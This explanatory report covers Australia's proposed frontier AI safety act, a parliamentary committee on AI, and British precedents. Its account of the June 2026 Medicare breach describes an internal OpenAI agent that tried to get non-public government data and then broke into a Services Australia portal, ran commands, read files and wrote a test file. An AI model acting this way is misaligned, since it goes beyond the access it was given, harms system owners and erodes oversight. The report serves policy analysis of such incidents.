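# A National AI Safety Act and a Joint Standing Committee on Sovereign AI: Design Options and Precedents

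## What would an AI safety act and a parliamentary committee on AI do?

An AI safety act would place binding safety duties on the companies developing the most advanced artificial intelligence and give a public body the power to enforce them. A parliamentary committee on AI would be a small group of members of parliament who gather evidence about the technology and report to their colleagues. The committee could not impose duties on anyone, and its influence would come from publicly asking ministers, officials and executives questions they might prefer not to answer.

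Australia does not yet have an AI safety act or a parliamentary committee on AI, but it is considering both. In November 2026 its government promised legislation and a regulator for the leading AI companies, and a parliamentary inquiry recommended a dedicated committee to monitor AI. The United Kingdom is a useful comparison because Australia modelled much of its parliament on the British one, and two British committees reported on AI that autumn.

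### From parliament to regulator and back

Both countries have the Westminster system. Whoever commands a majority in the lower house forms the government, and ministers are members of parliament who must answer to parliament. In Australia, a bill becomes an act only after both houses, the House of Representatives and the Senate, have passed it. An act can create a regulator, a public body with legal powers over an industry.

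A recent incident helps show how the parts would fit together. In June 2026, an agent built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software much as a person would.) *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox. Suppose parliament wants the government to be told sooner next time.

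The act would first set out a duty in general terms. For example, Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, lists rapid notification of incidents among the government's proposed requirements. Before "rapid" notification can be enforced, someone has to set a deadline in hours, decide which events count, and give companies a reporting address that an official monitors. Parliament usually delegates this work to the regulator, or to a minister acting on its advice, because changing an act means taking another bill through both houses, and AI moves faster than that. Under the Australian plan, companies would also have to comply with standards as the government updates them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

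The regulator then receives the notices, investigates doubtful ones and penalises companies that fail to submit them. The possible size of the penalties in Australia is unknown, since the government spoke of significant penalties without naming amounts.

A committee would examine the whole arrangement from outside. It could ask the regulator how many notices it had received and how late they were, the minister whether the regulator had enough staff to read them, and the company why it waited. It could also ask whether parliament had written the right rule, which a regulator is badly placed to do because its job is to apply the rule.

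A parliamentary committee can examine several regulators and identify gaps that none of them could describe from its own remit. In February 2026 Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, asked the equality, data protection and communications regulators which AI matters fell within their remits. Its report that September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, found that many regulators were tackling some AI harms but no single body was co-ordinating them, so people could suffer harm and have no way to obtain redress.

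The committee's weakness is that it can only make recommendations. The government must issue a formal response but may reject any of them. In Britain, the government had two months to answer the human rights report. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, none of the more than 40 recommendations in the Australian inquiry's final report is law, and the government must now decide what to do with them.

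### An institute is not a regulator

Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, before it proposed a regulator. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies AI models, usually without power to compel or punish anyone. Ministers Ayres and Charlton announced Australia's in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, which gave it the tasks of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and advising where the law might need updating. Hill (2025) reported that it would start work in early 2026.

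The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, a fuller statement of the policy than the ministers' announcement, says the institute supports existing regulators with independent advice, and those regulators keep responsibility for harms in their own fields. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for instance, still oversees AI in medical device software. The announcement is a little confusing about enforcement because the ministers promised that the institute would be able to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like a regulator's job. If the institute found a dangerous flaw in a new model, it could warn ministers, brief a regulator or publish its research, but neither document gives it a way to make the developer fix the flaw.

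Whether this matters depends on how far companies cooperate voluntarily. Britain has the longer experience, having founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the institute's work invaluable but lists three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the company and the public testers disagree about safety. The third is the hardest to do without, because a company that disputes the testers' findings can release the model anyway unless somebody has legal authority to prevent it. The committee argues that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to parliament.

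Regulators need expertise as well as legal authority. At the February hearing in London, the regulators warned that statutory powers alone would not be enough. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports their case for more funding and closer cooperation. A regulator that cannot judge a technical safety claim will end up taking the company's word for it, whatever its legal powers. This is a good reason to keep an institute after creating a regulator, and the Australian government intends the two to work together.

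### Select, standing and statutory committees

According to the Parliamentary Education Office, the Australian parliament's teaching service, most members of parliament other than ministers serve on committees, which usually have six to ten members from the government and other parties. Committees invite written submissions, hold mostly public hearings, and report their findings. A joint committee has members from both houses and reports to both. Other terms in committee names describe how long a committee lasts and where its authority comes from.

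A select committee is set up for one purpose and ceases to exist once it has presented its final report, according to *Committees*, a chapter of the Australian House of Representatives' guide to procedure. One example is the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which produced the November recommendations. Both houses created it by resolution on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*).

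A standing committee lasts for the life of a parliament, which in Australia means until the next election. It has a continuing role, so it can return to a subject and follow up on its earlier recommendations.

An act of parliament creates a statutory committee and sets out its particular powers. The Australian Parliament's *Infosheet 4* gives the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit as an example. The Parliament's *Types of committees and terminology* notes that all of Australia's existing statutory committees are joint. Abolishing one would require another act.

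The British House of Commons committee behind *Guardrails for growth* is called a "departmental select committee", but it is a permanent body that shadows a government department, which makes it much closer to what Australians call a standing committee.

The difference between temporary and standing committees has already affected AI policy. In March 2024 the Australian Senate set up a select committee on adopting AI, which reported that November. Its first recommendation, in the Australian Parliament's *Final report* (2024), was a dedicated act covering high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months later. By then the committee no longer existed, so it could not call the minister back to explain the delay. By August, the government had ruled out a single economy-wide framework, according to Webb and colleagues.

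A joint standing committee on sovereign AI, which is a possible design rather than an existing body, would avoid that problem. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the Australian inquiry's October letter to the prime minister asked for a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and review new regulation quickly when needed.

### Frontier models

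The proposed Australian duties would apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is the core of an AI system, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings, or weights, a company adjusts by training it on data.

Frontier AI is hard for existing regulators to oversee because it is general-purpose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that it can serve many purposes, while a conventional tool performs a specific task. The same model can draft a contract and look for security holes in a hospital's software. A medicines or banking regulator deals with the model only when it is used in medicine or banking, long after the developer has decided how to train it and what safeguards to add.

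Defining frontier AI relative to its time makes the law hard to draft. The Australian government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. This is clear enough for a public announcement, but it gives a court very little basis for deciding how many models qualify. A model can also fall behind the frontier within a year without becoming any less dangerous. Several laws elsewhere therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a measurable stand-in for capability.

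### Two meanings of "sovereign"

Australian politicians of all parties want the country to be sovereign in AI, and they do not always mean the same thing. One meaning is authority: the state can make the companies that operate on its territory obey its laws. The other is capability: the country can itself build, run or control the AI it depends on, with its own data, computing capacity and skilled people. (Australian policy documents also refer to Indigenous data sovereignty, which concerns the rights of First Nations peoples over data about them and is a separate subject.)

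The capability meaning has the longer record in parliament. The 2024 Senate committee recommended support for sovereign AI capability, according to the International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI*. The shadow minister for industry and sovereign capability is listed first on *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), the Opposition's statement welcoming the new joint inquiry. The government tends to combine the two meanings. In *AI in Australia's interests*, their July 2026 announcement of AI standards, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised to strengthen sovereignty both by putting legal obligations on large data centres and by securing more AI investment in Australia.

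The committee's remit would depend on which meaning of sovereignty parliament adopted. If sovereignty means authority, the committee would examine the relationship between the state and a handful of companies, including whether testers got the access they asked for and whether companies complied with the regulator's orders. Its regular witnesses would be the regulator, the safety institute, the security agencies and the companies. If sovereignty means capability, the committee would focus on the Australian economy, covering data centres, electricity, research funding, copyright and what the government buys, and would hear from witnesses such as energy officials, universities and publishers.

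The authority and capability readings are in some tension, because a foreign developer is a company to be wary of under the first and a prospective investor under the second. A committee with both jobs would be demanding safety evidence from the same executives it hoped to persuade to build in Australia.

Still, some of those involved think that the meanings belong together. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. According to So, she took this to require attracting training compute to the country. The joint inquiry's October letter proposed a similar bargain, in which companies could train new models in Australia on the condition that security agencies received early access to them. This makes sense, because a state has more leverage over a company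 with expensive equipment on its soil. But that leverage is limited, because a foreign company that trains a model in Australia still owns the model and can train the next one elsewhere if the conditions become too burdensome.

### Foreign companies, and what they know

Most frontier developers are foreign. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all American, sent representatives to Australia when the Australian inquiry wanted to hear from them. Britain is in much the same position despite its strength in AI research. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction.

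The Australian plan deals with this by imposing duties on companies operating in Australia, wherever they come from. The regulator can then use access to Australian customers as leverage. This works less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because a developer with no Australian office or contracts has little to lose by ignoring the regulator. The British committee warns that open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, and that many now come from China.

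The other difficulty is that the government knows less about AI systems than the companies that develop them. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it in September because the company chose to disclose it. Public funding will not close this gap quickly. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, puts the British institute's allocation in the 2025 spending review at around A$460 million, Singapore's institute at around A$11 million a year and Canada's at around A$50 million over five years. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. Even the developers' knowledge is limited. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that AI systems are opaque and that it is often unclear why they produce the results they do.

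This affects a committee most, because it is the last to receive information. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry at an October hearing that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run if a model reached the internet when it should not. Members could put that statement on the public record and hold the company to it later, but they had no means of their own to check whether the monitoring worked. A few days later, they wrote to the government asking it to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. A future committee could then question someone other than the company.

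## How did Australia come to propose an AI regulator and a new parliamentary committee?

At the start of 2026 the Australian government relied on existing laws and voluntary standards to manage AI. It had dropped plans for a dedicated AI act in 2025, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised binding national standards, mostly for data centres. In November, after the Medicare breach, he promised a regulator for frontier developers. The parliamentary inquiry ran during the same period, but parliament had set it up before anyone in the government knew about the breach.

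### The July speech

Albanese announced the standards at the University of Sydney on 15 July. *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?* (Matulionyte, 2026) reports that he called AI "a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media". He based much of his argument on that comparison. Australia had banned social media for children under 16, and he asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had set such limits a decade earlier. He said Australia was addressing AI sooner. He also argued that it had the land and energy companies needed for data centres, and should set its terms before they built.

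He committed to an Office of AI in his own department and a set of "Australian Standards for AI", with legislation for the standards to reach parliament early in 2027. The office opened that day to co-ordinate the work of ministers who had been handling AI sector by sector. He planned to seek the agreement of state and territory leaders in August, because the rules on location, energy and water involve every level of government.

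Most of the detail was about infrastructure. New large data centres would have to underwrite their own power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and put at least as much energy into it as they took out. Albanese also promised that artists would control whether companies could train AI on their work, and at what price.

The speech contained very little about the safety of AI models. Albanese said it was not the government's goal "to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", since that could drive investment away from Australia. In the accompanying release, Albanese and colleagues listed safety once among the requirements that the standards would make easier to verify, and left consumer safety to a later announcement. In that announcement, the Australian Government presented its priorities as speeding up protections already under way. Neither the July speech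 nor its release proposed a safety regulator for frontier AI companies.

Researchers welcomed the change of direction but wanted more. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot". Sue Keay, who directs the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thought the speech gave very little detail about public investment in Australian AI.

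### The Opposition proposes an inquiry

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was the Opposition's idea. When both houses created it on 20 August, Hastie and colleagues said they were pleased that the government had backed their initiative. Support from both sides gave the two largest political groups a stake in the result, and gave the committee a better chance of being heard than if the Opposition had forced the inquiry on an unwilling government.

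According to Webb and colleagues, the committee's terms of reference covered the economic, legal, security and social dimensions of AI, including its effects on national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards. The committee was also to consider whether existing laws were adequate and how much data sovereignty mattered. Its membership and reporting timetable were still under negotiation when the houses voted. Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, one of the three shadow ministers who had welcomed the inquiry, became a co-chair.

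By the day of the vote, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least eight days.

### What happened at the Medicare portal

Much of the public information about the breach comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the events in order.

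Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, as someone at the company had asked. It lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

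There the agent found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back, which showed that it could make changes there too. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

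The agent also accessed three systems besides the portal in June, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found the email the following afternoon in a daily sweep of the inbox, began checking the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

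The delay had three parts with different causes. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. Only better monitoring would have shortened that period, because a reporting deadline cannot help before the company discovers the incident. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and a legal deadline would directly address this part of the delay. The last nine days of delay occurred within the government. Agency staff handled the matter as a security vulnerability, as OpenAI had described it, so the body Australia had founded to understand advanced AI was among the last to hear.

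Because the agent was an internal system, rules that applied only to publicly released models would not have covered it.

### From disclosure to the October letter

The government made the breach public in late September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026). His government commissioned a rapid review that month. It also told departments to urgently check the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

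OpenAI published an apology on 29 September and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the joint select committee in early October. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, appeared at the same hearing (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Kwon also said that OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents, according to Xinhua. This removed one likely source of opposition to a reporting duty, although OpenAI could still contest the deadline, the definition of an incident and the penalty.

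The committee sent Albanese what it called early advice on the night of 12 October. Besides the independent experts, the early access for security agencies and the continuing parliamentary inquiry, it asked the government to immediately review the protections on all its data repositories. It also asked for a review of copyright settings, because companies were training models overseas on Australian work without paying for it. Duniam told reporters that copyright holders needed control over how their material was used and compensation for its use.

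A letter to the prime minister, sent before the final report, gave the government the committee's ideas while it was still deciding how to respond to the breach. The letter also caused an argument about independence. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports one senator's worry about interference and an accusation that the government had vetted the letter.

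### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. According to Bot Mutiny, its partners were Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The government was therefore reviewing itself, with help from the agency that had overlooked the email. On 10 November the government released only the 18 recommendations, but the review itself is now public.

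PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called the company's engagement since then constructive. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious cyber activity, and that they did not suit a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider policy implications early on.

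PM&C considered the incident significant more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for the damage it caused. This seems right on the public evidence. If OpenAI's account is correct, no patient lost any privacy. The case for regulation therefore rests on the likelihood of worse incidents rather than on the harm from this breach. The reviewers expected more incidents, citing comparable cases outside Australia that OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed.

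Several of the recommendations bear on the design of an act:

- Recommendation 1 is for closer exchange of information with frontier developers, including secondments and technical placements in the companies.
- Recommendation 2 is to keep encouraging those companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, in order to "maximise leverage" with them.
- Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents.
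- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of supporting timely reports of incidents and near misses. One example is legal protection for those who disclose them, similar to the existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyber attacks.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to the criminal law. The options are criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence, for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm.

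Recommendations 3 and 4 work against each other. A company is more likely to volunteer a near miss if the government cannot use the report against it, but a reporting duty with penalties depends on the government being able to use reports that way. An act could contain both if it let the regulator punish a company for reporting late but not for the contents of a prompt report.

The secondments in recommendation 1 also differ in purpose from the committee's plan to place experts inside the companies. Officials seconded to the companies would be there to learn and build a working relationship. The committee wanted its experts to report safety findings and incidents, which would sometimes put them at odds with their hosts.

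Some of the remaining recommendations concerned the government's own systems and agencies. The reviewers wanted agencies to share information faster, run fewer old systems and, where possible, expose fewer systems to the internet. An AI safety act would do little for any of this, and the breach was also a failure of an ordinary government server.

### The announcement of 10 November

The government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced the regulator on the same day. According to Xinhua, Albanese told reporters that legislation would establish the regulator and set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. His office published the plan as *New Australian AI safety and security protections*. The plan has six obligations, which White summarises in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* as covering extra cybersecurity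 safeguards, risk assessment, incident reports, third-party evaluation and disclosure of safety frameworks.

The reviewers had recommended that the government "consider" a mandatory incident reporting scheme, and Albanese promised one. He did not go further than the reviewers on criminal law. Accepting recommendation 8 commits the government only to having officials consider options, and Bot Mutiny found no detail on what form a change might take. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, did argue that nobody should be able to use the excuse that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

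The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that the companies were so wealthy it was almost impossible to fine them enough, and that the people in charge needed to be criminally liable.

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June breach. Albanese said the incident was minor for personal privacy but still serious, and that similar events elsewhere could have graver effects. When a reporter asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws had they been in force, he did not answer directly. OpenAI's late notice would presumably have breached a duty to notify quickly. Whether the intrusion itself would have breached the laws depends on whether the duty to maintain security controls requires a company to prevent intrusions or only to take reasonable care.

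News organisations, including The New Indian Express in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), presented the regulator as a response to the breach. The timing supports this, since the July speech had not proposed a regulator. The plan to legislate was already four months old, but it had mainly covered data centres and copyright, and the breach gave the government a reason to add frontier safety. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a string of hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had made governments uneasy well beyond Australia.

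### The final report and a dissent

The joint select committee delivered its final report about two weeks later. The government had already promised a regulator, so the committee's support could influence the regulator's design but not the decision to have one. The government's November plan dealt with the companies and the regulator but did not settle parliament's own role, so the proposal for a dedicated parliamentary committee could still affect whether one was created.

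Much of the report was about sovereignty in the sense of capability. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* lists investment in data centres, computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. The committee also wanted national standards for this infrastructure's effects on energy and water, close to what Albanese had promised in July. On training, the committee and the rapid review largely agreed that Australia should attract frontier companies and use their presence to get something in return.

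Senator David Pocock, an independent, wrote a 69-page dissent. According to the headline of CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, he accused the major parties of putting AI ahead of the community. A dissent puts an alternative on the record without changing the committee's recommendations, and a senator can propose that alternative as amendments when the government's bill reaches the Senate.

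The tabled emails appeared on 23 November, when the committee had finished its hearings and was about to dissolve. The committee therefore could not ask Services Australia why the email had gone unread or why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A standing committee could have called the agency the following month.

### What is promised and what is only recommended

No bill for the regulator is before parliament. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027 but has not yet made clear whether the July standards and the November safety duties will form one bill or two. "AI safety act" and "joint standing committee on sovereign AI" are therefore descriptions, not the names of an existing bill or committee.

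| Measure | Where it came from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of AI | July speech | In operation |
| Standards for data centres and protection for artists | July speech | Promised, no bill yet |
| AI safety regulator with power to penalise | 10 November announcement | Promised, no bill yet |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Rapid review and 10 November announcement | Promised, no bill yet |
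| "Failure to prevent" offence | Rapid review | Government has agreed to consider it |
| Independent experts inside AI companies | October letter | Recommended only |
| Early access to models for security agencies | October letter | Recommended only |
| Continuing parliamentary scrutiny of AI | October letter and final report | Recommended only |

The last item, the standing committee, is the easiest to carry out. The two houses could create it by resolution, as they created the select committee in August, while the regulator needs an act. If they did so early in 2027, the new committee could examine the government's bill before parliament voted on it.

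## Is a dedicated AI act needed, or would existing laws do?

The answer depends on the kind of act, because Australians have used "AI act" for two different proposals. A broad act would regulate high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, across the economy. A narrow act would regulate the few companies that develop frontier models, regardless of how customers use them. The government considered a broad act in 2024, dropped it in 2025 and promised a narrow one in November 2026.

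Existing laws can deal with many harmful uses of AI, though often only after someone has been harmed. They are much less useful when a developer loses control of a model that no customer has used yet.

### The three options of 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) gives the fullest official account of the choice. It proposes ten guardrails, which are duties on organisations that develop AI for high-risk settings or use it there. These organisations would have to manage risks, test their systems, make sure a person could intervene, and tell people when AI informed a decision about them. They would also have to give those people a way to contest the decision, and show that a system complied before putting it on the market. The paper's three options use the same guardrails but differ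 in where parliament would put them and who would enforce them.

One option was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Each government department would review the acts it administers and add any missing guardrails. Duties for AI in medical devices, for example, would go into the law on therapeutic goods, and the regulator that already oversees those devices would enforce them. Businesses know these laws, and the government could learn from the early amendments before making later ones. But some regulators might delay the work for lack of money or technical skill. The government could also add a duty to test AI before sale only to laws that already allow conditions before sale, as therapeutic goods law does.

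Another option was a framework act, in which parliament would write the definitions and guardrails once for other laws to adopt. These rules would have almost no force until parliament amended another law, such as consumer law, to refer to them. The consumer regulator would then enforce them with its existing penalties. Australia already has a law of this type, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring and investigation powers for other acts to use. A framework act would give every regulator the same definition of high-risk AI, but its guardrails could not apply to a company that no existing law covers.

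The last option was a whole-of-economy AI act with enforceable duties. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with extra powers, would enforce them. The act would set a minimum standard and would not apply where a sector's own law was at least as strict. The department took this idea from a Canadian bill that never became law. That bill excluded AI in medical devices because other Canadian legislation covered it. An AI act could bind developers in every sector before they released a system, which the other two options could not guarantee. The government would need time and money to set up a regulator and decide who was responsible for what.

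### Who wanted a dedicated act

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence reported two months later. In *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee's majority chose the whole-of-economy act. They wanted the act to define high-risk uses by general principles, with a list of examples that regulators could go beyond. The list would include general-purpose models, and the definition would cover any use of AI that affects people's rights at work. The chair, Tony Sheldon, was a senator from the governing Labor Party, so the government was under pressure from its own side.

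The majority wanted changes to existing laws as well as a dedicated act. They asked the government to extend work health and safety law to the risks of AI in workplaces, and to carry out proposals on automated decisions from a review of the Privacy Act.

The department's earlier findings support much of the argument for a dedicated act. It found that many Australian laws place duties on the business that uses AI but none on the company that developed it. Regulators often have to wait until harm has occurred, and penalties and thresholds for action vary between sectors. A developer's mistake can reach every business that uses its model, leaving each regulator to deal with a small part of the same problem.

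David Pocock, the independent senator who later dissented from the 2026 inquiry, also sat on this committee. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, supported all of the chair's recommendations but wanted some to go "further, faster". With Parliament about to begin its last sitting week of the year, he asked for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period. He also wanted the next budget to fund a national AI safety centre, citing Greg Sadler, chief executive of the Good Ancestors Project, a campaign group. Sadler had told the committee that the existing National AI Centre promoted AI adoption, which competed with safety, and that Australia needed an institute to think about "frontier safety risks with next generation models".

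Other campaigners supported legislation for different reasons. The consumer group CHOICE argued in its submission for whole-of-economy laws, with guardrails at every stage of the supply chain, because it worried about harm to ordinary customers. The campaign page *Mandatory Guardrails* praised the department's paper for acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through its use in weapons. Before the 2025 election, another campaign, Australians for AI Safety, called for a safety institute and an AI act with mandatory guardrails.

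These groups backed the same bill but had different concerns. Someone worried about unfair credit decisions and someone worried about an uncontrollable model can both sign a letter asking for an AI act, but they need the act to impose different duties.

### Who preferred existing laws

In their *Dissenting report*, the committee's two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, called an AI act a last resort, for gaps that the government could not close by amending existing laws. They thought any such act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" when Australian productivity was barely growing. They cited submissions from finance, governance and technology industry bodies arguing that corporate, privacy and consumer law already covered many uses of AI. They also opposed treating all AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk, because the extra paperwork could weaken the rules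 for uses that really were high-risk.

The same senators called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace". They thought existing law needed strengthening and that the government should try this first, legislating for AI only if it failed.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, gave similar advice in an interim report of August 2025, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. It wanted the government to finish reviewing existing laws for gaps and to pause work on mandatory guardrails in the meantime. AI-specific rules would come last, for harms that neither existing law nor new technology-neutral law could handle. (Technology-neutral law regulates conduct, such as misleading a customer, whatever tool the business used.)

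The Australian Government took the same view that December in its National AI Plan, which described existing law as strong and largely technology-neutral. The plan cited a Treasury review that found people buying AI products have the same consumer protections as people buying anything else. The government also promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation.

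The Australian Government repeated this policy in its April 2026 response to the Senate committee and listed the laws it was relying on, including privacy, online safety, competition and anti-discrimination law. It replied to the recommendations in groups by subject and didn't directly say whether it accepted the first, which called for an AI act, but its reply amounted to a refusal.

Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, found this hard to reconcile with the consultation that produced the guardrails, which ran for two and a half years and concluded that existing laws were inadequate (Fraser, 2026, *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*). The minister in charge, Ed Husic, lost the portfolio in May 2025, and the proposal disappeared with almost no explanation. The government may have had good reasons to change its mind, but it did not explain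 what had become of the gaps its own department had described.

### Duplication, cost, speed and gaps

A dedicated AI act risks duplicating existing rules for businesses that work in one sector. A bank already answers to financial regulators for how it manages its systems, and a second set of rules could add paperwork without making anyone safer. Exemptions would prevent much of this, although officials would first have to compare the AI act with every law it might overlap. Amending existing laws sector by sector, however, could leave a developer whose model is used in banks, hospitals and schools facing several versions of one rule. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected the burden on such companies to grow. Avoiding duplication is therefore a reason to use existing laws for specialised tools and a single act for general-purpose models.

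Neither side could put a figure on the cost of an act. McGrath and Reynolds cited forecasts that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy, but those forecasts don't measure how much of that gain an act would prevent. The department thought that low public trust was slowing adoption and that good regulation would speed it up, but it had not measured the effect either. The cost must depend heavily on how many businesses an act covers. A broad act would reach small firms, for which the department admitted that keeping the required records could be a major burden, while a narrow act would cover a handful of companies that can easily afford compliance staff.

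The record on speed is poor for everyone. The consultation on an AI act began in 2023 and produced no bill. Reform of existing laws has not gone much faster:

- A royal commission recommended rules for automated decisions by government in July 2023, after the Robodebt scheme had used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Three years later ministers were still developing the framework.
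- The government committed itself to a digital duty of care in late 2024. Two years later it has a draft bill.
- The attorney-general promised consultation on a second round of privacy reform in 2024, and the proposals came out in September 2026.

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent back a draft industry code for search engines because it did not account for recent advances in generative AI. She registered a revised version in September 2023, which took effect six months later. She could act quickly because the Online Safety Act had already given her office the power to register binding codes. This example suggests that how quickly regulation adapts depends less on whether an act is about AI than on whether parliament has let a regulator update the detailed rules.

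The argument about gaps matters most, because even opponents of an AI act would accept one where amendments to existing laws could not close a gap. Parliament can in theory close almost any gap by amendment, but an amended law needs a regulator with suitable powers and staff who understand the subject. Australia has such regulators for hiring, lending and medicine, but in 2024 it had few rules of any kind on training general-purpose models, and so no obvious law to amend.

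### Acts about uses and acts about developers

Under a broad act, duties depend on the setting in which AI is used. If an employer uses AI to choose staff, the duties apply whether the software is a frontier model or a simple scoring program. A narrow act bases duties on the company and its model, so a developer has duties even if nobody has used the model. Dangerous uses of ordinary models fall outside a narrow act.

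The 2024 proposals mixed these approaches. The Senate majority wanted a list of high-risk uses to include general-purpose models, although a model is not itself a use. Because such a model can serve so many purposes, a list of uses does little to help a regulator decide which duties should apply. The department treated general-purpose models as a separate category of high-risk AI. It also put one clearly developer-based rule in its record-keeping guardrail, which would require any organisation training a large and potentially dangerous model to disclose the training run to the government.

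The act planned in November 2026 is narrow. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes it as part of the planned legislation for the Australian AI Standards, applying to companies that develop and operate frontier models. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, reports that a September consultation paper had already proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting.

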